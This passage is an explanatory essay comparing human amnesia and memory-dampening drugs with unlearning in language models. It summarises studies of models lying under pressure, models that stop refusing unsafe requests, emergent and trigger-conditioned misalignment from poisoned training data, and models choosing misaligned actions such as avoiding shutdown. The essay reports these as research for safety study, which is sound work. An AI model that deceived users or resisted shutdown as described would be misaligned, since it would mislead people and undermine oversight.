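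Developers also commonly distill models, but mainly to make them cheaper to run. These accounts don't show how often developers unlearn anything before distilling.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well the filtering works. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what leading developers had published by 2025 and found no precise account of what any developer had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result.

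## What remains of a person's character when memories are lost

A person may be cautious because of an old accident, or patient because of years spent caring for a relative. A treatment that removed the memory of such an experience might remove the trait too. Propranolol can't test this, because people who take it still know what happened. Amnesia is a better test, because a brain injury sometimes erases months or even a lifetime of remembered events but leaves the person able to answer questions.

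### Self-knowledge without memories

In 1995 an 18-year-old student known as W.J. fell and hit her head during her second term at college. Five days later, she couldn't recall any event from the previous six or seven months, nearly all her time there. She still knew which classes she had taken and the names of her teachers and friends. In *Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Patient*, Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom (1996) describe reading her 24 everyday words and asking for a personal memory from the last six months to go with each. She produced none, whereas three students without amnesia found a memory for 96 percent of the words.

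W.J. also rated how well each of 80 adjectives had described her since she arrived at college. Four weeks later, when most of her memories had returned, she rated herself again. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.74, compared with 0.78 for two women without memory loss. Her first ratings correlated at 0.65 with her boyfriend's ratings of her, the same as in couples without amnesia. She accepted 19 unflattering adjectives, such as "boring" and "undependable", and rejected eight flattering ones, such as "polite", so she wasn't just picking flattering words.

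She might have been describing herself as she was in high school, which she remembered better. To check, the researchers also had her rate her high-school self. Those ratings correlated only 0.53 with her later ratings of herself at college. Klein and colleagues infer that during her amnesia she knew something about who she had become at college, even though she couldn't remember being there. This inference is less certain than the finding that her ratings were stable. The difference between the two correlations passed a one-sided test (t = 1.71) but would have failed the usual two-sided one. W.J.'s memories also came back, so they were still stored during the amnesia and may have influenced her answers.

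That explanation is less likely for K.C., a patient of Endel Tulving's who permanently lost all memory of the events of his life after a motorcycle accident in 1981. The accident also changed him from an extroverted thrill-seeker into someone reserved and rather tranquil, according to *Memory as Social Glue*. More than ten years later, Tulving had him rate his own traits twice. Klein and colleagues report that his two sets of answers agreed 78 percent of the time, and that his answers agreed with his mother's 73 percent of the time. These percentages are hard to judge without knowing how much agreement to expect by chance, since two people who both choose mostly pleasant adjectives will often agree. But Juskenaite, Quinette and colleagues (2016), in *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation*, add that K.C.'s ratings matched his mother's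 view of his present personality and not his former one, so he had somehow learned what he was now like without remembering anything he had done since the accident.

Tulving thought that K.C. had learned this the way people learn facts about the world. Juskenaite and colleagues propose instead that people can judge their own traits by imagining a situation and noticing how they are inclined to react. Someone deciding whether he is independent might imagine facing a problem he can't solve and notice whether his first impulse is to ask for help.

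Their proposal would also explain the case of D.B., a 79-year-old patient whose heart had stopped, which deprived his brain of oxygen. Klein (2014), in *Sameness and the self*, reports that D.B. couldn't recall anything he had ever done, or even the year of his birth, but rated his own traits much as his daughter rated them. He could not rate *her* traits accurately, as we would expect if he was relying on his own inclinations, because he had no such access to hers. Klein instead proposes that the brain stores knowledge of one's own traits separately and that this store is unusually resistant to damage. To decide between the two explanations, researchers could test patients soon after their personality changes, before they have had time to learn about the change. Juskenaite and colleagues knew of no study that had done so.

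Other patients have known their current character less well than K.C. did. In *Who Are You?*, researchers followed seven people who could no longer form new lasting memories of facts or events. The patients' ratings of themselves stayed stable over a year but differed from their caregivers' ratings. The gap narrowed when the caregivers described the patients as they had been before the injury, so the patients seemed to be describing their former selves. K.R., a woman with Alzheimer's disease, also seemed to describe her former self. *Retrograde amnesia abolishes the self-reference effect in anterograde memory* (Stendardi, De Luca and colleagues, 2023) describes S.G., a man who had lost memories of his past and was less certain than other people about his own traits.

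All these ratings measure what patients know about their character, and the character itself could change without their knowing. K.C.'s character did change, though his self-knowledge stayed intact. The change probably came from his widespread brain damage, which included the amygdala and the thalamus, rather than from his memory loss, but a single case can't prove that.

### Fears, moods and tastes

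Patients' reactions are more direct evidence of their dispositions. About a century ago, the Swiss doctor Édouard Claparède hid a pin in his hand and shook hands with an amnesic patient. *The Remains of the Day in Dissociative Amnesia* reports that the next day she refused to shake his hand but couldn't recall why. This anecdote is about one woman, but later research fits it. *Like a rolling stone*, an article on psychotherapy for people with profound amnesia, reports that such patients can learn the emotional value of an experience and base decisions on it.

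Bechara, Tranel and colleagues (1995), in *Double dissociation of conditioning and declarative knowledge*, tested only three patients in their fear-conditioning experiment. The patient with amygdala damage learned the facts but not the bodily reaction, the patient with hippocampal damage acquired the reaction but not the facts, and the patient with both kinds of damage acquired neither. A double dissociation, in which each of two abilities can fail while the other works, suggests that the two depend on different parts of the brain.

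The patient with only amygdala damage resembles the volunteers who lost the startle response after propranolol but kept the facts. However, the volunteers lost a reaction they had already learned, whereas Bechara and colleagues tested new learning in people who already had brain damage. The patient with only hippocampal damage therefore shows that a fear can form without knowledge of its cause. This doesn't show that a fear would survive if that knowledge were removed later, although we would expect both results if the brain stores the fear and the knowledge separately.

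Moods can also outlast the memory of what caused them. Feinstein, Duff and Tranel (2010), in *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia*, studied five people with damage to the hippocampus. The patients watched about 20 minutes of sad film clips on one day and happy ones on another. Five to ten minutes later, they remembered few details or none, but the sadness or happiness lasted 20 to 30 minutes.

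According to Memory Key, a website about memory research, people without amnesia stayed happy for about as long as those with it but recovered from the sad clips sooner. The site presents this as a challenge to the idea that weakening the memory of a trauma will relieve the sadness. Half an hour of sadness after a film is weak evidence for that challenge, and propranolol is meant to weaken a learned reaction to reminders rather than a lingering mood. The experiment is more relevant to a treatment that deletes the facts of an event, since it shows that a person can stay upset without knowing what happened.

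Tastes and habits that took years to form sometimes survive amnesia and sometimes disappear. *The Remains of the Day in Dissociative Amnesia* describes a 58-year-old man who lost his memories of the past and even had trouble recognising food by sight or taste, but still disliked coffee and tomatoes. Another patient, a heavy smoker, stopped smoking as soon as his amnesia began. Tramoni, Khalfa and colleagues (2008), in *Undifferentiation of Somatic Responses to Emotions in a Case of Functional Amnesia*, note that patients who lose memories of their past without any brain injury often report flattened emotions. We can't tell whether losing the memories caused these changes, because whatever caused the amnesia could also have caused the changes directly.

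### Whether families still see the same person

Families see much more of a person's character than adjectives and handshakes cover. Strohminger and Nichols (2015) surveyed 248 people, mostly spouses and partners of patients with Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). Alzheimer's typically begins with memory loss, while frontotemporal dementia often makes people less honest, less empathetic and less concerned about social rules. ALS, which mainly affects movement, served as the comparison.

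| Average answer | ALS | Alzheimer's | Frontotemporal dementia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Still the same person underneath (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| How deep the changes go (0 to 100) | 54 | 75 | 81 |
| Seems like a stranger (1 to 4) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |

The three diseases interfered with daily life about equally, so their overall severity doesn't explain the differences. To find out what does, Strohminger and Nichols had respondents rate how the patient had changed on 64 traits. They compared the 15 traits most closely related to morality, such as honesty and loyalty, with the 15 least related to it, such as humour and curiosity. They then estimated how much each kind of change contributed to the sense that the patient was no longer the same person:

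loss of identity = (0.73 × moral change) + (0.15 × loss of language) − (0.03 × memory loss) + other terms

Each quantity is measured in standard deviations, so the numbers are comparable. Only moral change and loss of language had effects that chance could not easily explain. Change in the non-moral traits had almost no effect.

The data don't support a claim as strong as Strohminger's, in the Association for Psychological Science's *How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits, Not Memory*, that memory loss by itself doesn't make someone seem like a different person. The estimate across all three diseases relied on one rating of memory loss and 15 ratings of moral change, and a rougher measure tends to make a cause look weaker than it is. When Strohminger and Nichols used five ratings of memory loss in a separate analysis of the 114 Alzheimer's patients, its estimated effect rose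 to 0.28, about half that of moral change. This was not statistically significant (p = 0.097), but a real effect could easily go undetected in a group that size. Moral change still predicted the answers better than memory loss did in every analysis.

One person also supplied all the ratings for each patient, so a wife who feels that she is living with a stranger may judge her husband's loyalty more harshly because of that feeling. And people who say that someone is "not the same person" may only mean that he has changed a great deal. *The moral self and moral duties*, which reports related experiments, argues that such answers partly reflect beliefs about identity but concedes that its design could not fully separate identity from similarity. The survey measures only how other people perceive a patient's identity, and Strohminger and Nichols acknowledge that patients might judge themselves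 differently.

Other research explains why moral character can deteriorate when memory is not the main problem. *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, a 2026 review, reports that people with the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia often treat accidental harm as intentional and attempted harm as acceptable. Their loss of empathy is associated with shrinkage in the amygdala and parts of the frontal lobes. The review does not link this loss to the hippocampus, which is important for remembering events.

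### What memory does for the self

A long philosophical tradition nevertheless ties the self to memory. In the late seventeenth century, John Locke wrote that a person's identity reaches as far back as their consciousness can extend to past actions and thoughts. On the usual reading, a woman is the same person as a certain girl only if she can remember what the girl did. By that test, W.J. stopped being the student who had arrived at college when she lost her memories, and became her again when they returned a few weeks later.

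Klein sets out two early objections to Locke's account. Joseph Butler argued that it is circular, because my apparent recollection of an action counts as a memory only if I did it, so memory already presupposes identity. Thomas Reid imagined a boy who is flogged for robbing an orchard and becomes a brave officer and later a general. The officer remembers the flogging, and the general remembers the officer's victory but has forgotten the flogging. On Locke's account the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy, which is a contradiction.

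Derek Parfit's theory of psychological continuity avoids Reid's problem by connecting the general to the boy through a chain of overlapping links, so the general doesn't have to remember the flogging. Besides memories, the links include intentions, beliefs and character traits, most of which W.J. kept during her amnesia. The amnesia cases therefore count against Locke's account much more than against Parfit's. *Personal identity, possible worlds, and medical ethics* raises a different difficulty for theories like Parfit's, which is that people treat moral traits as more important to identity than other psychological links. A defender could reply that surveys of what people believe about identity can't settle what it consists in.

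Narrative accounts hold that people make themselves who they are by understanding their lives as a story in which earlier events explain later ones. On this view, amnesia does more damage to identity. According to *Memory as Social Glue*, K.C. couldn't relive any event from his life or imagine personal events. Someone like him may know that he is patient but be unable to recall how he became so, or to picture in detail how he will spend next weekend. Hoerl and McCormack (2024) argue in *The history of episodic memory* that Tulving always considered this awareness of oneself in time the defining feature of episodic memory.

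People usually remember an adjective better if they have considered whether it describes their present or future self, but S.G. did not benefit in either case.

Klein objects to memory-based accounts in general because some patients who have lost all their episodic memories still feel they are the same person over time. That is a good reason to think the *feeling* of continuity doesn't require remembering events. It is a weaker objection to the narrative view, since a patient can feel continuous with his past without being able to tell anyone what happened in it.

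### From brain injury to a single memory

None of these patients had a targeted removal. Injuries and diseases damage many functions at once, and researchers tend to write up the most striking patients. If character changes, the damage may have changed it directly rather than through the memory loss, as probably happened with K.C. If character survives, some of the lost memories may still be having an effect, as W.J.'s might have been.

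The comparison is still informative because these patients lost far more than any targeted treatment would remove. D.B. couldn't recall a single episode from his 79 years of life, but his description of himself still largely matched his daughter's. Many dispositions evidently survive the loss of the episodes that formed them, so removing one episode would probably leave most of a person's character intact.

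The exceptions are likely to be dispositions that a person maintains by remembering the reason for them. Someone who gave up drinking after causing an accident may think of the accident whenever a friend offers him a drink, and without the memory he might accept. A learned reaction doesn't depend on remembering its cause. If Rita Magil forgot her crash completely, she might still tense up at crossroads without being able to explain why, much as Claparède's patient drew back from his hand.

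## When removal changes a model's dispositions and persona

People can forget an event but keep the caution or fear it caused. In language models, the effect of unlearning on dispositions has so far depended largely on what developers remove. Removing facts about one subject has had little measurable effect on a model's character, but removing a habit, such as refusing certain requests, has also changed the model's behaviour on other subjects.

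### Facts about one subject

Researchers usually test only for side effects they expect. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, looked for unexpected ones in Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter model. They gave the same prompts to the original Llama2-7b and the altered version. For each group of related prompts, one language model read about 20 pairs of answers and proposed a difference between the two versions. A second model then used that description to guess which version had written some new answers. They counted a difference only if the guesses were better than chance after correcting for the number of differences tested.

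None of the proposed differences passed this test on 135 groups of prompts about personality and values. About 10 passed on 50 groups of prompts that mostly asked for text about particular people and things. The altered model more often left blanks, gave vague answers or got someone's role wrong. These differences were small. Given one answer from each version, the second language model would have told them apart at most 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing.

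The method can detect a change in character if the change is large enough. When Pope and colleagues instructed another model to adopt each of 36 personas in turn, the method identified the persona in every run. It also found about 41 differences on the 135 groups of personality prompts after the researchers changed just ten facts in Llama3-8B with ROME, which edits facts directly in the weights. The edited model kept bringing up Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, probably because one of the edits involved Tirana, the Albanian capital. It also became more willing to justify harm or deception. A standard personality test that measures only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" showed almost no change.

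The Harry Potter result shows that light unlearning can cause no detectable change in a model's answers about personality and values. It is weak evidence about thoroughly removing virology from a much larger model, because it comes from one small model released in 2023 and one subject with unusually distinctive vocabulary. Unlearning also changed that model only lightly, which may be why its persona didn't noticeably change. The audit covered typical single answers, so it would miss rare failures and changes that build up over a conversation. The result also doesn't show that unlearning is safer than editing, because the two interventions used different models as well as different methods.

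Honesty about the forgotten subject is a harder test. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) requires an unlearned model to say that it doesn't know the answer and to stick to that when asked again, while staying honest and capable on everything else. None of the nine methods tested met this standard. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its risks to the heart, a model treated with RMU invented a description, and one treated with negative preference optimization repeated meaningless tokens. Models treated with gradient ascent often chose "I don't know" on multiple-choice questions, but mostly because of its position in the list. When the researchers shuffled the options, these models chose it at close to the chance rate.

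When a model invents answers after unlearning, it may not have become less honest, because it may already have tended to guess when it lacked knowledge. The model retrained without some of the TOFU authors also invented most of its answers about them. To tell whether unlearning changed the tendency to guess, researchers could compare the unlearned model with a retrained one, or ask the original model about subjects it never learned. Gu and colleagues also found that further training could help a model decline to answer. Their method trains the model's internal state on the forgotten subject towards a direction associated with refusal. It nearly doubled the share of questions on which the model declined to answer twice in a row, compared with the next best method.

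### Refusals

In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) removed a disposition instead of facts. They used prompts from public safety tests to train two models to stop refusing unsafe requests, then measured refusals in other areas. The table shows the percentage of prompts each model refused.

| Prompts | Mistral before | Mistral after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
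| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety (the target) | 94 | 37 | 98 | 18 |
| Cybersecurity | 67 | 10 | 93 | 13 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 39.5 | 100 | 62 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 96.5 | 100 | 71 |
| Medical and legal | 46 | 17 | 42 | 33 |
| Harmless requests | 42 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 10.5 |

Mistral's refusals fell about as much on bias as on the target, but its MMLU score fell only from 59.1 to 58.0. That drop was small partly because the researchers stopped training early to limit the loss of general knowledge. Even so, a developer who checked only general knowledge would have missed a large change in behaviour.

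The spread was much narrower when Mushtaq and colleagues removed refusals about cybersecurity. Mistral's refusals on safety prompts fell from 94 to 64 percent, but those on bias barely changed. Before unlearning, the direction that represented safety in an early layer of Mistral overlapped with the internal states for all the other areas, while the direction for cybersecurity overlapped mainly with safety. These overlaps match the pattern of lost refusals and may explain it, much as entanglement between subjects predicts collateral damage to knowledge. But the comparison covers only two removals and one layer, and the researchers give no correlation coefficient.

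They call the spread "emergent misalignment", but they counted only refusals, not the malicious answers that the term usually implies. A model that stops refusing questions about religion hasn't necessarily become prejudiced against any religion. Qwen also stopped refusing most of the harmless requests it had previously turned down, which is an improvement. The simplest explanation is that the training weakened a general readiness to refuse rather than corrupting several separate values.

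Adding examples of refusals from the affected areas to the retain set helped some areas more than others. Mistral's refusals on cybersecurity recovered fully, but those on bias rose only to 56.5 percent.

### Lying under pressure

Some dispositions are unwanted only in certain situations. For example, a model may know that Concorde was assembled in Filton but agree with a user who names another place when its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) tells it to please users. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) tried to remove this response to pressure without removing the knowledge, much as propranolol is used to weaken the emotional response to a memory without erasing the memory.

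Tang and Khanna built the forget set from questions that a model answered truthfully without pressure but falsely under pressure. The obvious remedy, training the model to give its unpressured answer under pressure, removed almost all the lying but also taught the model to ignore the system prompt. The model stopped following harmless instructions and revealed secrets it should have kept, a failure they call context blindness. A comparable outcome for Rita Magil would have been to stop feeling afraid at crossroads because she no longer noticed them.

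They solved this by changing the reasoning the model learned to write before its answer. In the new examples, the model first acknowledges the pressure and then decides to answer truthfully anyway. They also added harmless system prompts to the retain set, along with the original model's responses. In two 32-billion-parameter models, deception on new questions fell from 50–67 percent to 1–2.5 percent, and the models followed harmless instructions about as well as before. As with other suppressed behaviours, a little further training brought most of the deception back.

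Benchmarks of lying and general ability did not detect context blindness, nor would a test that only checked whether the model could still say where Concorde was assembled. Tang and Khanna found it because they separately tested legitimate uses of the system prompt.

### A whole persona

A persona combines many dispositions, so no list of forbidden answers can cover it. In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried to remove five personas (sycophantic, hallucinating, impolite, apathetic and evil) from six models. They used system prompts to elicit these personas, which were not the models' usual characters, and measured how strongly they still appeared after unlearning. An AI judge scored forgetting from 0 (the persona dominated the answers) to 100 (no detectable trace of it).

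They first tried existing methods on the impolite persona in Llama-3.1-8B. After 30 updates, negative preference optimization had cut one measure of how well the model could reproduce its old rude answers by about 80 percent, but the forgetting score rose only from 5.3 to 8.5 because the model was still rude in different words. Gradient ascent and RMU scored 73.7 and 75 because the models had mostly stopped producing meaningful text. Their answers scored only about 1 out of 100 for quality, and the judge could assess the persona in just 19 of 250 answers after gradient ascent and 3 of 250 after RMU.

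The researchers' own method, PACE, uses pairs of answers to the same question, such as one rude and one respectful. The average difference between the model's internal states during the two gives a direction for rudeness. PACE then looks at the state just before the model answers a prompt that asks it to be rude, and measures how far this state lies along the rude direction:

erase loss = max(0, rude position − respectful position + margin)

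Suppose the rude prompt puts the state at 5, the respectful prompt puts it at 2, and the margin is 1. The loss is then 4, and it reaches zero once training lowers the rude state to 1. After that, this loss stops changing the model, whereas gradient ascent would continue to change it. A second loss keeps the rest of the state pointing in the same direction as the respectful one, so the model can still answer sensibly.

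With longer training, PACE reached forgetting scores between 75.5 and 100 for four personas in each of the three smaller models. General ability fell in most cases, by up to 5.7 points. Negative preference optimization sometimes did almost as well, but its score on the sycophantic persona was 99.5 in Llama and zero in Gemma. PACE did not remove the personas completely. When an attacking model reworded the request up to five times, PACE's score on Llama's sycophantic persona fell from 99.5 to 75.5.

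Li, Shi and colleagues write that the edited model may still be able to describe the persona it no longer enacts. That is the closest parallel in this research to the effect of propranolol. Volunteers on the drug remembered the facts but lost the startle response. Similarly, a model could explain what flattery is and recognise it in a letter without flattering anyone. None of the study's four scores measures whether the model can still describe the persona, but asking it to define sycophancy and pick out examples would be a simple check.

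Context blindness could also explain PACE's high scores. A model that ignored its system prompt would no longer be rude when asked to be, and it might still do fairly well when asked to be respectful, since assistants normally are. The general ability score includes a test of following instructions, but that test makes up only a quarter of the total. Tang and Khanna's tests with harmless system prompts would show whether PACE removed the persona or made the model less responsive to instructions.

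### What takes the place of the removed behaviour

PACE and Tang and Khanna's method both specify what the model should do instead. This choice can affect a model's dispositions even when the target is factual knowledge. RMU pushes the internal state on dangerous text in a random direction. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, replaced that direction with one that represents a trait:

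target state = original state + (strength × trait direction)

For truthfulness, they found the direction by training a simple classifier to separate true from false answers in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They also tried the opposite, removing the part of the state that lay along the truth direction. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Zephyr-7B.

| Change to the state on dangerous text | Dangerous knowledge | MMLU | TruthfulQA, one correct answer |
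| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54.4 | 58.4 | 39.0 |
| Push in a random direction | 25.6 | 55.9 | 38.4 |
| Push towards truth | 28.2 | 54.9 | 44.9 |
| Remove the truth component | 32.9 | 52.0 | 26.1 |

The random push and the push towards truth removed similar amounts of dangerous knowledge, but only the push towards truth raised the TruthfulQA score. Removing the truth component lowered that score by 12.9 points. The researchers used half of TruthfulQA to find the direction, and the multiple-choice test may include some of the same questions, so part of the gain may be specific to this benchmark. But pushing the state on dangerous text towards positive sentiment also changed how the model judged sentiment. It labelled 45 percent of negative film reviews as positive, up from 13 percent, compared with 17 percent when the direction was random.

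A developer is unlikely to hit such a trait by accident with a random direction. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues show that the overlap between a random direction and a given trait direction exceeds ε with a probability of at most

2 × exp(−(d − 1)ε² / 2)

where d is the number of values in the internal state. For Zephyr-7B, d is 4,096, so the probability of an overlap above 0.1 is less than three in a billion. This may be part of the reason that RMU can damage knowledge without giving the model a new character. It doesn't rule out other side effects, since later layers still have to process a state they never encountered in training.

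The choice between deletion and replacement also matters for training data. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on a mixture of bad medical advice and ordinary chat, after which 28.5 percent of the model's coherent answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Deleting a quarter of the bad advice before training lowered this rate only to 26.8 percent, while replacing the same quarter with correct answers lowered it to 19.5 percent. Deleting half lowered it to 26.3 percent, and replacing half lowered it to 14.1 percent.

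This experiment edited the data before the harmful training, so it isn't strictly unlearning. It shows that removing some causes of a bad disposition may do little if the rest remain, and that good examples can counteract them. Part of the benefit came from including good medical answers, even to different questions. When Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad advice and added correct answers to other medical questions, the rate was 23.1 percent.

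### Leaving out text about misbehaving AI

Models may also learn how an AI assistant behaves from what people write about AI. If so, stories about rebellious machines could encourage the behaviour they describe. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining*, using models of 6.9 billion parameters. They filtered most text about AI out of one model's training data, along with unflattering descriptions of fictional machines such as HAL 9000. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown.

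The model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for the model trained on filtered data. On a second set of questions, based on textbooks, the rates were 40 and 22 percent. Adding text reduced misaligned choices more than removing it did. When invented documents about well-behaved AI systems made up about 1 percent of the training data, the rate fell to 9 percent on the first set and 6 percent on the second.

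With two options in varying order, a model with no preference would choose the misaligned action about half the time. The model trained on ordinary data was therefore close to indifferent, and filtering gave it a moderate preference for good behaviour. That is a smaller change in character than "45 percent misaligned" might suggest. Quiz answers are also weak evidence of what a model would do as an agent with real tools.

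Part of the effect lasted through later training in helpful and safe behaviour. When prompted to give helpful, harmless and honest answers, the model trained on ordinary data still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model that had seen the added documents. Surprisingly, a model that had seen extra text about *misbehaving* AI also behaved better than the one trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early examples of bad behaviour may make it easier to train against. If that is right, removing every description of misbehaviour could also remove examples that help later training.

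Dispositions acquired this way can be fragile. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*) trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about shipping dispatchers who follow a charter even when it costs them money. They then trained it on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and the highest profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13 percent.

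In conversation, the model that now mostly chose profit still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, so a model's description of its values can stay the same while its choices reverse. This is another reason to be cautious about Pope and colleagues' finding of no change, because their personality prompts mainly elicit a model's descriptions of itself. Self-ratings by patients with amnesia have the same weakness.

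### Why a narrow change can spread

Mushtaq and colleagues borrowed the term emergent misalignment from Betley and colleagues, who trained models on about 6,000 examples of insecure code and found that the models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. The effect largely disappeared when the examples presented the code as material for a security course. Explanations of this effect are relevant to unlearning, which can also change behaviour on many subjects through a small set of examples.

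One explanation is that the examples change the model's persona. In Marks, Lindsey and Olah's persona selection model, a language model learns many characters from its original training data, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, insecure code is evidence that a different sort of character is writing, and that character also behaves badly on other subjects. Li, Shi and colleagues connect this theory to findings about two kinds of direction in a model's internal states. Persona vectors let researchers strengthen or weaken a trait such as flattery, and the Assistant axis is a similar direction related to the default character.

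Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for such a structure before any harmful training. Qwen2.5-14B was given the same answers twice, once with an instruction that the speaker was reckless and once with an instruction that the speaker was cautious. The model's internal states differed along similar directions across four unrelated topics. Blocking these directions during harmful training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking as many random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time.

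This is good evidence that the directions can cause broad misbehaviour, but weaker evidence that they explain how misbehaviour spreads beyond the training examples, because blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in those examples. If the model never learned to give the bad advice, it had nothing to generalise from. Attempts to remove the disposition from the finished weights failed.

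Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that a prompt's closeness to the training data explains a model's evil answers better than an evil persona does. They measured how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt in the original model's internal state. After harmful training, closer prompts produced more evil answers, and the rank correlation between distance and evil answers averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. They reason that a wholly evil character would be evil regardless of distance. When they instructed the original models to be evil, without harmful training, the average correlation was close to zero.

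The results behind that average differ widely. In Olmo, one of the four models in this comparison, the correlation was −0.66 with the evil instruction and −0.65 after harmful training, so the correlation could not distinguish a persona from the effect of training. The headline correlations also look stronger because they come from the layer that gave the best result for each model.

The directions that Li, Dai and colleagues extracted from misaligned models provide a better argument against one shared persona. In Olmo, the directions from training on bad medical advice and bad financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical. The directions from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, at −0.04. Blocking the insecure-code direction in the model trained on medical advice even raised its misaligned answers from 4.5 to 15.3 percent. Insecure code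 and medical advice had therefore changed different things in Olmo.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that the original model's internal states on the test prompts, before harmful training, predicted 20 to 50 percent of the variation in later alignment scores. The training data, chance and other causes account for the rest.

A persona can depend on context, which would make the two explanations compatible. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when users said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when users said they were bored on a fishing trip. In a similar experiment, in which 20 percent of the training data was insecure code, the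 rate was below 0.4 percent on ordinary questions and 22.3 percent when the system prompt asked for answers formatted as code. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models can learn "conditional personas", which appear only when a prompt resembles the harmful training data.

Conditional personas resemble the renewal of an extinguished fear in a new setting. They also show how an audit after unlearning could miss a new disposition, which may appear only in prompts that share the forget set's subject and format.

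Some apparent changes in a model's persona may come from quirks of the training data or from the side effects of fine-tuning in general. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that a misaligned model seemed to recover after about 40 examples of good financial advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared when the researchers matched their lengths. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) notes that even training on *secure* code can make a model somewhat less aligned, so it counts only the additional misalignment from insecure code.

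Nadaf's results show why that control matters. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8 percent of the time after training on the same kind of code presented as educational material. The persona explanation predicts the reverse. Studies of unlearning need a similar control, a copy of the model given the same number of updates on harmless text. Without one, we can't tell whether a disposition changed because of what the model forgot or because any further training would have changed it.

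### When to expect a wider change

The target is probably the best first clue to whether removal will change a model's dispositions. Removing a habit such as refusing is likely to affect answers on many more subjects than removing a narrow set of facts, such as the names of Harry Potter's friends. But the ten edits to Llama3-8B show that targeting a fact can still change dispositions, especially when the method edits the weights directly.

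Closeness to the removed material helps predict where a model's dispositions will change. Refusals fell most widely when the target's internal representation overlapped with many other areas, and harmful training had more effect on prompts close to the training data. A developer removing dangerous virology knowledge should therefore first check the model's honesty and caution on vaccines, infections and other medical questions, using prompts in the same formats as the forget set. Averages over unrelated prompts could hide a change there.

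Unlearning is also more likely to spread to other behaviour when the training examples don't distinguish the unwanted behaviour from wanted behaviour that responds to the same cues. Tang and Khanna's model learned to ignore system prompts because its first forget set didn't show that some instructions still mattered. A retain set of only encyclopedia articles would protect facts about the world but would contain no examples of a model keeping a secret or declining a request.

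These conditions are reasonable guides, but they haven't been tested as rules. Most of the unlearning experiments varied one or two factors in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. None varied the type of target, its closeness to other behaviour and the contents of the retain set all within the same model, so we can't say which matters most.

### Long conversations

A persona should also stay consistent over time, and these experiments provide little evidence about that. Pope and colleagues judged single answers and left conversations for future work. Gu and colleagues asked a question a second time. Li, Shi and colleagues went furthest, testing five-turn conversations, and found that PACE kept the sycophantic persona's forgetting score between 94.5 and 99.5 throughout. This shows that the removed persona did not return, but not whether the remaining persona stayed consistent.

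Unlearning could cause trouble later in a conversation because a model continues from everything already said, including its own mistakes. If it invents an answer about a forgotten subject on the third turn, it may defend that answer on the tenth, or contradict it and become evasive about other things. A patient might also make up a story to fill a gap in memory, but would have a lifetime of other habits to fall back on. We don't know whether a model's persona is as stable as those habits.

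A useful study would run the original model, the unlearned model and a copy given the same amount of harmless training through the same conversations of at least 100 turns. The forgotten subject would come up partway through some conversations but not others. Researchers would measure honesty, caution and willingness to follow instructions at regular intervals, using both choices with consequences and questions about the model's values. If the unlearned model became less consistent only after the forgotten subject came up, the gap in its knowledge would be the likely cause. If it became less consistent in every conversation, unlearning would have changed its persona more generally.

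## The ethics of altering memory and which arguments apply to models

A treatment that weakened one memory and damaged nothing else might still be wrong to use. Kolber (2006), in *Therapeutic Forgetting*, quotes two people who would disagree about using it. A mother whose two teenage sons died after a speeding patrol car hit their car wrote that she needed every detail of that night for the manslaughter trial and for her own well-being. Someone with severe PTSD wrote that they would sell their soul to be rid of the flashbacks.

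Much of the debate responds to *Beyond Therapy*, a 2003 report by President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics. The Council was sceptical of drugs that dull memories but made no policy recommendations. Kolber, a law professor, answered its objections one by one.

### Dulled memories and dulled consciences

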